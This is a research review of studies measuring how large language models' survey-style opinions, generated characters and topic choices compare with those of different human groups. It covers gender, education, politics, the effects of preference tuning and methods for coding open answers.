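The model exaggerated the gap between men and women on nine of the ten topics with one prompt and on eight with the other. It did so on divisive topics such as abortion, but also on health and science, where real men and women differed little. It even gave different ratings for men and women on claims such as "A circle is round", which Neumann and colleagues had included to check that raters were paying attention. The exaggeration was usually larger with the prompt that mentioned the person's gender twice, the second time just before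 the answer. On abortion, the model's gap exceeded the real one by 0.56 on the study's standardised scale with that prompt, and by 0.24 with the prompt that mentioned gender once.

The small human sample makes this exaggeration more convincing, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was wider than a human gap that chance had already widened. The measure ignores direction, so chance differences between a few men and a few women on a claim add to the human gap and never cancel out.

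Later models made the opposite error. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) repeated the test on the same claims with three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models. The table gives the results for abortion. A plus sign means the model's gap was wider than people's.

| Model | Gap between "man" and "woman" ratings | Difference from the human gap |
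|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 2.09 | +1.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 1.09 | +0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 1.27 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 | −0.89 |
| Llama 3 | 0.06 | −0.89 |
| Mistral Large | 0.26 | −0.69 |
| Titan Text Premier | 0.30 | −0.65 |

Judging by the two columns, real men and women differed by about 0.95 points. The gap was more than twice as wide in answers from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and almost absent in answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3. The four newer models also understated the gap on the other three divisive topics. On topics such as entertainment and health, all three GPT-3.5 versions showed wider gaps than people did.

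The update from the June to the November 2023 version also changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's neutral ratings of abortion claims by an average of 0.81 points. A shift that large could change whether the model's default answers are closer to women's or men's, so the original finding about men and abortion may hold for only one version of the model.

The follow-up study also checked whether a model's neutral answers could represent people in general. If they do, they should fall somewhere between its answers as a man and its answers as a woman. Neumann and colleagues tried four neutral prompts on the four divisive topics. Mistral Large's neutral ratings never fit any mix of its "man" and "woman" ratings. Those of the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fit a mix only for abortion, and Llama 3's only for claims about Black Americans and, with two of the prompts, illegal immigration. When a model's default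 answers fit no such mix, the main problem is that at least one of the three sets of answers must be wrong, not which group the default sides with.

More recent work has also found that models' answers differ too little between personas. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 on World Values Survey questions about gender, politics and religion. The models answered as each of 100 real respondents, described by details such as sex, education, religion and decade of birth. With ordinary prompts, they chose the person's actual answer to the gender questions 33% to 40% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

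In a second experiment, the models first wrote opinions that somebody with each characteristic might hold. For half of the questions, they wrote the same opinion whatever the characteristic. In one case, a man with a mid-level education had agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 have had extensive training on human preferences, and Yu and colleagues suspect that this training has fixed certain views in place. They did not test this by comparing models with and without the training.

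A model whose answers vary little may still not lean the same way on every question about gender. *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of American survey respondents and had it respond to four statements about gender roles. Its answers were more egalitarian than the real respondents' about women who earn more than their husbands (by 0.69 human standard deviations) and about working mothers (0.15). They were less egalitarian about women as business executives (0.23) and as political leaders (0.05). Nearly all of the model's answers fell in the most common human category. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had no consistent egalitarian outlook. Because the model was answering from assigned profiles, this result does not describe its default answers.

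### Who appears in what models write

When a model writes a story, it has to make the main character a man or a woman, and this choice may not match the opinions it gives when asked directly.

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested this with 22 roles, including engineer, cook, hairdresser and carer for elderly relatives. They asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually fills each role in their country. They then put the same question to eight models, including GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small. Finally, they asked the models to write scripts and other media about a person in each role, using prompts that didn't mention gender, and recorded the gender of the main character.

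When asked directly, the five general-purpose models largely agreed with the survey, with an average correlation of 0.81. Their answers corresponded to roles that were 44% male on average. In the generated media, the average was 66%, closer to the roughly 75% found in studies of film and television. For cooks, the male share rose from 16% in the direct answers to 79% in the generated media, although "cook" was mistranslated as "police officer" in the Yoruba prompts, which may have affected the latter figure.

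To calculate these percentages, Kazemi and colleagues converted answers such as "most often men" to 75% male, and counted a script with no clear single protagonist as half male and half female. They therefore advise relying more on the direction of the differences than on their exact size. When they reduced the direct answers to the same three categories as the scripts, about three-quarters of the shift remained.

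The shift also depended heavily on the language of the prompt.

| Country and language | Male share when asked directly | Male share in generated media |
|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
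| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |

In English, the characters were about evenly divided between women and men for all four countries. The strong male majority came from Hindi, Yoruba and, to a lesser extent, Swahili. Testing only in English would have missed most of that majority, and testing only in Hindi would have greatly overstated it for people who write in English.

The direction of the shift varied by role. Scripts about legislators, doctors and engineers had fewer men than the models' direct answers implied, while scripts about cooks, teachers and people playing with children had more men. One model, UlizaLlama3, wrote about women slightly more often than its direct answers implied. Its developers had adapted it for Swahili using conversations mainly from pregnant women and new mothers, which suggests that training data can affect who appears in a model's stories.

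The human survey is an imperfect standard because Kazemi and colleagues recruited respondents through Facebook. The samples are younger, more urban and more educated than the four countries' populations, and only 30 respondents were American. Still, the American answers followed official employment statistics closely (correlation of 0.95 across 12 occupations). The Indian answers did so for formal jobs (0.89) but not for informal ones, where official statistics tend to undercount women.

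Kazemi and colleagues cite other studies that found too many women in AI-written stories and personas. They attribute the difference from their own results to their prompts, which specified a role, a nationality and a language, and to different ways of identifying a character's gender. Results also varied by model in *The Personality Trap* (2026), where models invented people to fit a set of answers to a personality test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, while two Llama models produced more men.

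Asking a model for its views and counting the characters in its stories can therefore give opposite results. Kazemi and colleagues' direct questions would suggest that the model's views of these roles are close to those of local people, while its Hindi scripts would suggest that it defaults to men in nearly every role. Neither test measures whether the model's answers match women's opinions, since a story about a man may express views that are more common among women.

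The same model can rate harm to women and men very differently in one scenario and identically in another. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) had recent models rate scenarios in which the victim was either a woman or a man. For abuse, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rating was 1.48 when the victim was a woman and 7.00 when the victim was a man, but for torture it was 7.00 for both. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averages for abuse were 4.87 for a woman and 7.00 for a man. Claude Fable 5's averages differed little, ranging from 4.79 to 5.10 across all four scenarios.

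### Non-binary people

Researchers cannot yet say whether default answers resemble those of non-binary people, because the surveys they use for comparison rarely identify non-binary respondents. Zhang and colleagues compared only men and women. Kazemi and colleagues also used two categories, so that they could compare their results with official statistics and studies of film. Neumann and colleagues' questionnaire offered a non-binary option, but none of the 27 raters chose it.

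The problem is hard to solve with ordinary surveys because they include so few non-binary people. If 1% of respondents in a survey of 2,500 people were non-binary, there would be 25 of them, and the margin of error on a question that split them evenly would be about 20 percentage points. Detecting a lean of ordinary size would require a survey that deliberately recruited many more non-binary people.

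There is more evidence about how models portray non-binary people. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models describe themselves as people from 15 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. They counted the words that were unusually common in each group's descriptions compared with a reference group's (men, for gender comparisons), and measured how much the descriptions within each group varied in meaning. The descriptions of non-binary personas had the most such words and varied the least, while those of male personas were among the most varied. Not every distinctive word reflects a stereotype, but when a model describes all members of a group in much the same way, its descriptions fail to represent most of them.

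Lutz and colleagues also compared the personas' opinions with those of real Americans, but had to leave out the non-binary personas because the survey data had no such category. Their results therefore do not show whether those personas' opinions were as stereotyped as their self-descriptions. Stereotyping was lower when the prompt suggested gender and ethnicity through a name and title instead of stating them, or presented them as answers in an interview.

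In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants described some of ChatGPT's responses as condescending and stereotypical.

Models can also mention non-binary people too often or avoid the subject. In *The Personality Trap*, 29% of the people GPT-4o invented were non-binary, far above their share of any country's population. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), 16 models rated how strongly people would associate physical features with different genders. The models declined to answer significantly more often about the non-binary category. Researchers who drop these refusals lose the most data about non-binary people, who are already the group with the least data.

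## Does the lean run the same way on every subject, and what produces it?

Models' answers came closer to women's on questions about values and closer to men's on questions about harm, so a lean on one subject may not carry over to the next. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, a study of how models answer opinion polls, challenged two existing accounts of models' answers and proposed one of their own:

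- **Representativity:** a model mirrors the population, so its answers can stand for people's.
- **Social bias:** a model favours certain social groups, whatever the subject.
- **Machine bias:** a model errs strongly on each question and varies its answers little, but the direction of the error changes at random from question to question.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave an early, careful version of the idea that models mirror people. In *Out of One, Many*, they assumed that a model contains many distributions of answers and that a description of a person selects the right one. They called the quality of the match "algorithmic fidelity". A model's default answers could lean even if its answers under persona prompts matched each group, so a default lean alone does not refute their view.

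### What each account predicts

Suppose a town votes on six proposals. The table shows how far the average answer of the town's progressives, and of each of three imaginary models, is from the town's average, in standard deviations of the residents' answers. A plus sign means more support.

| Proposal | Progressives | Mirrors the town | Favours progressives | Machine bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the library on Sundays | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
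| Open a night shelter | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Add street lighting | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Close a street to cars | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Add police patrols | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Cut the local tax | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

The model that favours progressives and the model with machine bias are both about half a standard deviation from the town on average, so a researcher can tell them apart by the signs of the gaps but not by their average size. If the researcher fits a line through zero, the progressives' column accounts for 97% of the squared gaps for the model that favours progressives and about 0.1% for the model with machine bias.

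With dozens of social groups to choose from, one will fit almost any set of errors by luck. The researcher should therefore pick the best-fitting group on half of the subjects and test it on the other half. Each question also needs several wordings and option orders, because changing these alone can reverse a lean. A model may well combine a steady lean toward one social group with errors specific to each question. The share of the errors that the group explains on new subjects shows how much of each there is.

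### Closer to the well-off and well educated

The best-known evidence for social bias comes from OpinionQA, a collection of US polling questions that Santurkar and colleagues built in 2023. It has 1,498 questions on 23 broad topics, with answers from 60 demographic groups. A model's representativeness is the average alignment score between its default answers and those of the whole public or a single group.

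Most of the nine models agreed with the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Base models came closest to moderates and people with lower incomes, although near-even answers may explain much of that. The OpenAI models trained further on human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, wealthy, well educated and not religious. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models, so such training does not always move a model the same way.

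The political lean was modest on this measure. According to the summary in *AI political opinions differ from most Americans*, text-davinci-003 scored 0.718 when compared with Democrats and 0.679 when compared with Republicans. When prompted to answer as a member of each party, it scored 0.767 for Democrats and 0.748 for Republicans.

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA, which uses questions from international surveys. By default, the model they tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

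In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) later examined what such countries have in common. They put 47 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-3.5 Instruct and compared its answers with those from 64 countries and territories. The model's answers were closer to those from countries that were more Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). Because these traits tend to occur together, Qi and colleagues entered all five into one regression. Only wealth (a standardised coefficient of −0.47) and being Western (−0.32) still predicted a smaller distance between the model's answers and a country's. The model also matched some populations outside the West fairly well, including those of East Asia and Russia.

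Newer models show a similar pattern among Europeans. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times and took the model's most frequent answer. For each of 50,116 people in 30 countries, they then calculated

similarity = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

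and averaged it over the questions. People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs had higher scores. Those who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who felt least comfortable, which is about a fifth of a step on a five-point question. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, and Swedes 0.09 higher than Bulgarians. Reweighting the countries to have the same social make-up hardly reduced the differences between them.

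Other results do not fit the idea that the models answer like an urban, online elite. People on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than city dwellers did. The people who spent the least time online and those who spent the most both matched better than average.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score (0.745) and Mistral Large the second highest (0.708), but both tended to pick the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so it scores well without resembling most people's views. Wightman and colleagues found that a tendency to give extreme or moderate answers did not explain the main differences between groups, though it may explain part of them, especially for these two models.

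Their confidence intervals also come from resampling people, not questions. Even a model with large random errors would end up closer to some groups than to others on a fixed list of questions. All ten models deviated in broadly similar ways, which would be unlikely if each erred independently, but the models may share the same errors.

The choice of questions affects the results. For most models, a person's country explained much less of the score on 21 questions about basic personal values than on the full list. Wightman and colleagues suspect that the differences by religion come partly from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, where most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. If so, averaging the scores makes a lean on a few subjects look general.

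### Errors that change direction

Boelaert and colleagues found that the models' answers had a strong bias and low variance on each topic, and that the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. An earlier version of *Machine Bias* reports that the answers to each question covered only a small region of the range of social positions, and that this region changed from question to question. Boelaert and colleagues conclude that critics are right to distrust synthetic respondents, but probably for the wrong reason, since the critics expect the same social groups to benefit every time.

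"Random" here means that no social group accounts for the pattern of errors. Each error may still have a cause, such as the order of the options or a phrase that often appears in the training text. Repeating the questions in other wordings would show which errors come from the subject and which come from the questionnaire.

Research on European surveys suggests the same. In *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, Geng, He and Trotta (2024) gave models the sex, birth year and country of real respondents. When GPT-3.5 answered as women on whether governments should reduce income differences, its average answer was close to that of real women, but its answers hardly varied.

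The size and sign of the errors depended on the model and the prompt. For Germans' responses to the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the average error on the five-point scale was −0.12 for DeepSeek-V2 and +1.37 for GPT-4o. Adding the person's occupation to the prompt cut GPT-4o's error to +0.33 and changed Mistral 7B's from +0.47 to −0.13.

In several other findings, the lean disappears or reverses from one subject to another. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more egalitarian than Americans on two statements about gender roles and less egalitarian on two others. The models in Barmettler's study looked left-wing on a questionnaire and centrist on referendums. Motoki et al. (2025) found that the degree and direction of ChatGPT's political skew depended on the theme.

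Santurkar and colleagues measured how consistent each model's lean was across topics. They found the group each model matched best overall, then calculated the share of topics on which it also matched that group best. If a model's closest group varied randomly from topic to topic, this share would be slightly above one in five for a trait with five groups. The share was fairly low for most models, and even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were generally liberal, came closest to conservatives on topics such as religion. But the feedback-trained models came closest to highly educated people on most topics.

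These findings fit a mixture of two patterns better than any single account. AI answers seem to lean slightly but fairly steadily toward those of educated and well-off people, and they also contain errors that vary by question. The political lean is less steady than the educational one. How large the steady lean is relative to the question-specific errors in current models remains uncertain, because errors in opposite directions cancel out when averaged over questions.

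### Equal treatment of two sides

Most of the laboratories' own political tests measure whether a model treats two sides alike, not where its answers fall in the range of human answers. Anthropic uses pairs of requests on the same topic, written from opposing political perspectives. The score reflects, among other things, how well the model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) explains. Anthropic acknowledges that people don't agree on how to define or measure political bias.

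The automated version runs thousands of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them, while polite and neutral, did not do what the user had asked. The test's results therefore depend on what the grader counts as equal treatment.

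OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, describes a test that uses open-ended requests like those ChatGPT users make. The test covers text answers but not web search. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The bias usually consisted of stating personal opinions, covering one side more fully than the other, or heightening the user's emotion.

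None of this shows where a model falls in the range of human answers. A model could write equally good cases for and against Sunday opening, and still choose "in favour" whenever it is asked to pick. It would pass a paired-prompt test but lean compared with the town's opinions. A model that copied the town's mix of answers would state an opinion each time, which counts as a form of bias in OpenAI's test.

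Treating political parties equally can conflict with representing the public accurately. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The models took on the profiles of 1,322 Americans from an earlier survey and listed four words to describe the supporters of each party. Both the real respondents and the base models used negative and extreme words more often for Republicans than for Democrats. The tuned models showed a much smaller difference, so they treated the parties more equally but represented the public less well.

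Approval ratings better reflect the slant users perceive. In the test by Stray and colleagues, GPT-5.4's default answers leaned toward the more liberal side by that measure. But approval depends on tone and completeness as well as position, so one side can approve of an answer more even if it doesn't support that side's position.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) measures position by comparing Llama 3.1's predictions with the answers that Swiss political candidates gave to a voting-advice questionnaire in 2023. It also shows how an average can mislead. Suppose the candidates split evenly on a question, and the model gives a 51% probability to the answer that each candidate did not give. The model is wrong about every candidate, but its average prediction is near one half, so its measured bias is close to zero.

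### Who writes the training text

People who write much of a base model's training text influence its answers more than people who write little. Developers rarely publish who wrote their training text, so this cause is hard to test directly, and Qi and colleagues used substitute measures. Neither the number of internet users in a country nor their share of the population helped to explain the model's closeness to rich and Western countries. Internet freedom accounted for roughly a quarter of the link between a country's wealth and the model's closeness to it. This measure covers obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights, so it reflects how freely people can write what they think.

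Internet freedom may also be a proxy for other factors. Qi and colleagues point out that companies may recruit the people who judge models' answers from the same freer countries. Most of the link with wealth remained after the researchers controlled for internet freedom.

Geng and colleagues suspect that a shortage of training text also explains why models imitated Bulgarians worse than Germans, Greeks or Italians. Bulgaria again came last among the 30 countries in Wightman and colleagues' study, which used newer models and no persona prompts. Neither result shows that the amount of text is the reason. Authorship of the training text alone does not easily explain why AI answers closely match those of Europeans who hardly use the internet.

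### Who judges the answers

In preference tuning, a model writes several answers to a request, a rater marks the best one, and further training makes similar answers more likely. The raters' views can enter the model this way even if nobody intends it. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled OpenAI's hired raters, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. Almost none of the raters were 65 or older, and people over 65 were among those the models matched worst. The resemblance suggests that the raters' views may have shaped the models, but base models, which hadn't gone through preference tuning, also matched older people badly.

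The standard mathematics of preference tuning shows how a small majority of raters can have a large effect. Suppose a base model says yes half the time, and 60% of raters prefer yes. The reward for yes is then higher than the reward for no by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Fully optimised tuning multiplies the odds of yes by

exp(0.41 / β),

where β sets how firmly the training holds the model to its starting point. If β is 1, the tuned model says yes 60% of the time, as the raters would. If β is 0.1, it says yes 98% of the time.

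With the same β of 0.1, if only 45% of raters prefer yes on a question, the model would say yes 12% of the time. A modest difference between two groups of raters can therefore reverse a model's usual answer. Because the narrow majority may favor yes on some questions and no on others, the same process could also produce large errors in both directions. In practice, raters judge whole replies for accuracy, tone and usefulness, and seldom compare a bare yes with a bare no.

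Comparing base and tuned models cannot isolate the raters' influence, because developers change several things at once. They train the model on examples of instructions being followed, teach it to refuse some requests and tell raters what to reward. Anthropic also trains Claude on written character traits, including some about political even-handedness, so a company's own decisions shape the answers too. A direct test would tune copies of one base model on the judgements of different groups, such as people over 65 and people under 30, and then ask each copy the OpinionQA questions.

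### The pull toward typical answers

Tuned models repeat themselves much more than base models. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 factual questions from Qwen3-14B before and after tuning, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of questions before tuning and on 28.5% after. Because the questions were factual, part of this loss of variety may be an improvement, and similar wording is only a rough guide to similar content.

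The loss of variety affects whose opinions a model represents. Santurkar and colleagues adjusted each political group's answers so that nearly all of them were the group's most common answer. For liberals and moderates, text-davinci-003 matched these adjusted answers better than the real, more varied ones.

The pull toward the most common human answer can look like machine bias. A model that always gives that answer is 0.32 standard deviations too low on the street-lighting question and 0.50 too high on the Sunday-opening question. It follows one simple rule, yet its errors are large, their direction changes from question to question, and its answers to the same question never vary. Researchers who find machine bias should therefore subtract the errors this rule would produce and see how much remains.

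How much sharper answers reduce accuracy depends on how much people agree. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate people's answers, found that base models were generally more accurate on questions where people disagreed widely, while tuned models did better where people largely agreed.

Tuning does more than sharpen a model's answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled nearly 26 million choices by 208,021 people in psychological experiments and measured how much probability models gave to those choices. Tuned models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. If tuning only made a model repeat its favourite answer more often, that answer would stay the same and match people's choices at least as often as before. It matched them less often, so tuning must also change which answers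 a model favours.

The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for those tuned to reason. But it has grown from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. Further training need not have this result, because the effect depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, which researchers tuned on people's choices in experiments, predicted choices in new tasks better than its base version, by 0.28 standard deviations.

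### Socially desirable answers

People often give survey answers that make them look good, and models can do the same. In an interview with Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), Aadesh Salecha and Johannes Eichstaedt describe giving models a Big Five personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. After about five questions, a model's answers began to shift toward higher extroversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and lower neuroticism. Telling the model that it was taking a personality test produced the shift from the first question.

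Rewording the questions or shuffling their order did not change the shift toward desirable answers. Reversing the questions, so that a high score became the less desirable one, only partly reduced it. Eichstaedt and Salecha think the shift comes from the models' training text and from preference tuning, but they did not isolate the effect of either. The shift does not appear everywhere. In the study by Mei and colleagues, GPT-4 described itself as less agreeable than most people.

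Lyman and colleagues' comparison gives better evidence that tuning contributes to the lean. They gave six base models and their tuned versions 450 short prompts, in which a person with a stated identity says that they like, dislike or feel neutral about a group, and the model has to supply the person's opinion. A third of the prompts expressed dislike. About a third of the base models' answers were negative, but only about 9% of the tuned models' answers were negative, even though their prompt included an instruction not to editorialise. When the person liked the group, base and tuned models gave much more similar answers.

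Tuning thus removed mainly one side of the human range, which is enough to create a lean. But in the task that asked for four words about each party, the tuned models mentioned social groups less often than the base models did, which brought them closer to the real respondents. Their descriptions were also more positive than those of the base models, which had been too negative, but the tuned models were not negative enough. The two kinds of model needed slightly different instructions, which may account for some of the differences.

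How people act in games also differs from the behaviour people approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made while bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. When both used the same prompt format, the base models were still ahead by about five to one.

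The result reversed when players had no shared history. Tuned models won about four times as often as base models on single-round games, and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games, before anyone had a reason to retaliate or return a favour.

In the single-round games studied by Shapira and colleagues, tuning moved the models' predictions toward the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect at that equilibrium, which few people would call socially desirable. This result doesn't fit Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that tuning trains models to predict the behaviour people endorse. Tuning seems to favour textbook answers as well as kind ones, so the direction of the lean depends on the textbook answer to each question.

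## Do AI answers bring up some topics too often?

On several questions that researchers have tested, AI answers bring up some topics more often than people's answers do. In a survey that asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, answers probably written by chatbots mentioned scientists far more often than other answers did. When asked for Germany's most important problem, three models mentioned the country's values and political culture two to four times as often as Germans did. But AI answers are usually longer than people's, so they have room for more topics, and a simple count can exaggerate how much a model favours any one of them.

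Multiple-choice questions can hide this kind of lean, because the researcher decides which topics are available. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Too Open for Opinion?* that studies using models to simulate people should ask open questions. Of 53 such studies they reviewed, only 11 used any free text and four relied mainly on it. They draw on survey research, where open questions let respondents raise topics that nobody foresaw and express minority views, and steer them less. Asking a model an open question removes the researcher's influence over the list of topics but not the model's own habits, so it is a good way to study those habits. However, somebody has to sort the free text into topics, and the sorting can itself create differences.

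### Counting topics fairly

A fair comparison of topics has six steps.

1. Put the same open question to people and to the model, with the same limit on the number of topics.
2. Mix the two sets of answers and remove anything that shows where each came from.
3. Write one codebook, which is a list of topics with rules for recognising them, from a sample of both sets.
4. Have two people code every answer independently, without knowing its source.
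5. Check how well the coders agree, separately for human and AI answers, then settle the disagreements.
6. Compare each topic's share in the two sets, correcting for the number of topics.

A codebook based only on human answers has no code for topics that appear only in AI answers. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), a framework for auditing codebooks written by AI, reserves a code for relevant content that fits nowhere else. If that code fills up mainly with AI answers, the codebook needs more topics. The framework also requires each topic to have a definition, an example, and a description of similar content that doesn't belong.

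It is hard to hide from coders whether a person or a model wrote an answer. *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues, 2024) compared answers about Germany's most important problem. People wrote 2.3 words on average, while the three models averaged between 26 and 44. Llama 2 used the phrase "the most important problem facing Germany" in 96% of its answers, although the prompt forbade introductions. Any coder would soon recognise the model. One remedy is to split the answers into single mentions, delete the stock phrases, and show coders one mention at a time.

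Simple percentages overstate how well coders agree on rare topics. Suppose two coders each find water shortages in 10 of 100 answers, but only five of those answers are the same. They agree on 90 answers, since both found the topic in five and neither found it in 85. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

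Two coders who each marked 10% of the answers at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The coders need a clearer definition before anyone compares how often people and models mention water.

Researchers have to check coder agreement separately for the human and AI answers because a difference in coding can look like a difference in topics. If coders miss water shortages in a third of the terse human answers that mention them, but in none of the AI answers, which use full sentences, the model will seem to raise the topic 50% more often than people even if both raise it equally often.

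With a codebook of 16 topics, the Holm correction requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/16, or 0.003.

### Long answers mention more of everything

Suppose researchers ask 100 people about the problems facing their town, and ask a model the same question 100 times. Each person names one problem, while each AI answer lists four.

| | Human answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 |
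| Topics named in each | 1 | 4 |
| Mentions of any topic | 100 | 400 |
| Answers that name water shortages | 20 | 80 |
| Water's share of answers | 20% | 80% |
| Water's share of mentions | 20% | 20% |

Counted per answer, the model raises water shortages four times as often as people do. Counted per mention, it raises them exactly as often.

The share of answers that mention a topic measures how often users will read about it. Someone who asks this model about the town's problems has an 80% chance of reading about water, however many other problems are on the list. The same share is the right one for a researcher who wants to report what percentage of respondents mentioned water. Using the model in place of people would change that result from 20% to 80%. The share of mentions is a better measure of whether the model favors water over other topics.

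In this example, the model may have no preference. If the town has five problems and a fifth of the residents name each one, a model that picks four of the five at random will mention each problem in 80% of its answers.

The share of mentions can also mislead when a topic is very common. When an answer names four topics, each gets only a quarter of its mentions. If 60 of the 100 residents name housing and the model names it in every answer, housing gets 60% of human mentions but only 25% of the model's. The model then seems to mention housing too little by share of mentions, but too often by share of answers (100% against 60%). Long answers spread mentions more evenly across topics, so common topics look under-mentioned and rare ones over-mentioned.

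Researchers can report both counts, but it is better to ask everyone for a single topic, which makes the two nearly equal. When answers name several topics, a bootstrap should resample whole answers.

Models don't always keep to the length they are given. *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents* (Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with 1,024 Americans whom the research organisation NORC had asked which problems the government should work on. When told to answer like a respondent who writes 10, 50 or 100 words on average, the models tended to write more. Their answers differed considerably in length from people's even when the question had the same wording.

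In *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, NORC researchers Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025) report much the same for a different question. They asked five models and about 1,000 people what AI means to them. None of the models matched people in length or variety of vocabulary, though their answers were about as easy to read. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo further on 100 human answers brought it closer to people on all three measures. It then gave answers such as "hype" and "Robots that can think and learn" instead of a paragraph defining artificial intelligence. Neither NORC study counted topics, so they show how common the length problem is but not which topics the models favour.

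### Drones and dinner guests

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) counted the topics in answers to an online survey that asked Americans how drone operators should handle data about them. They compared 46 sets of answers that had probably come from a chatbot with 153 others. Those 46 came from participants who had pasted in text in suspicious ways or admitted using AI, so some answers may be in the wrong group. Two researchers each drafted a codebook, then merged their drafts and coded the answers independently. Their agreement was 0.65 on a measure similar to kappa that allows several topics per answer, and they then settled every disagreement.

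| | Suspected AI answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Themes per answer (median) | 4 | 1 |
| Words per answer (median) | 31 | 12 |
| Asked for data to be deleted | 11.1% | 29.6% |
| Average similarity in wording (0 to 1) | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Average similarity in meaning (1 = the same) | 0.535 | 0.347 |

The result for deletion is striking because the suspected AI answers, with about four themes each, had more room to mention it, yet did so about a third as often. If the percentages are shares of answers, as the wording suggests, then deletion made up only about 3% of the AI mentions, and the model under-mentioned it by either count. If they are shares of mentions, deletion could have appeared in up to 44% of the AI answers, and the comparison per answer could reverse, so studies of topics need to state which count they use.

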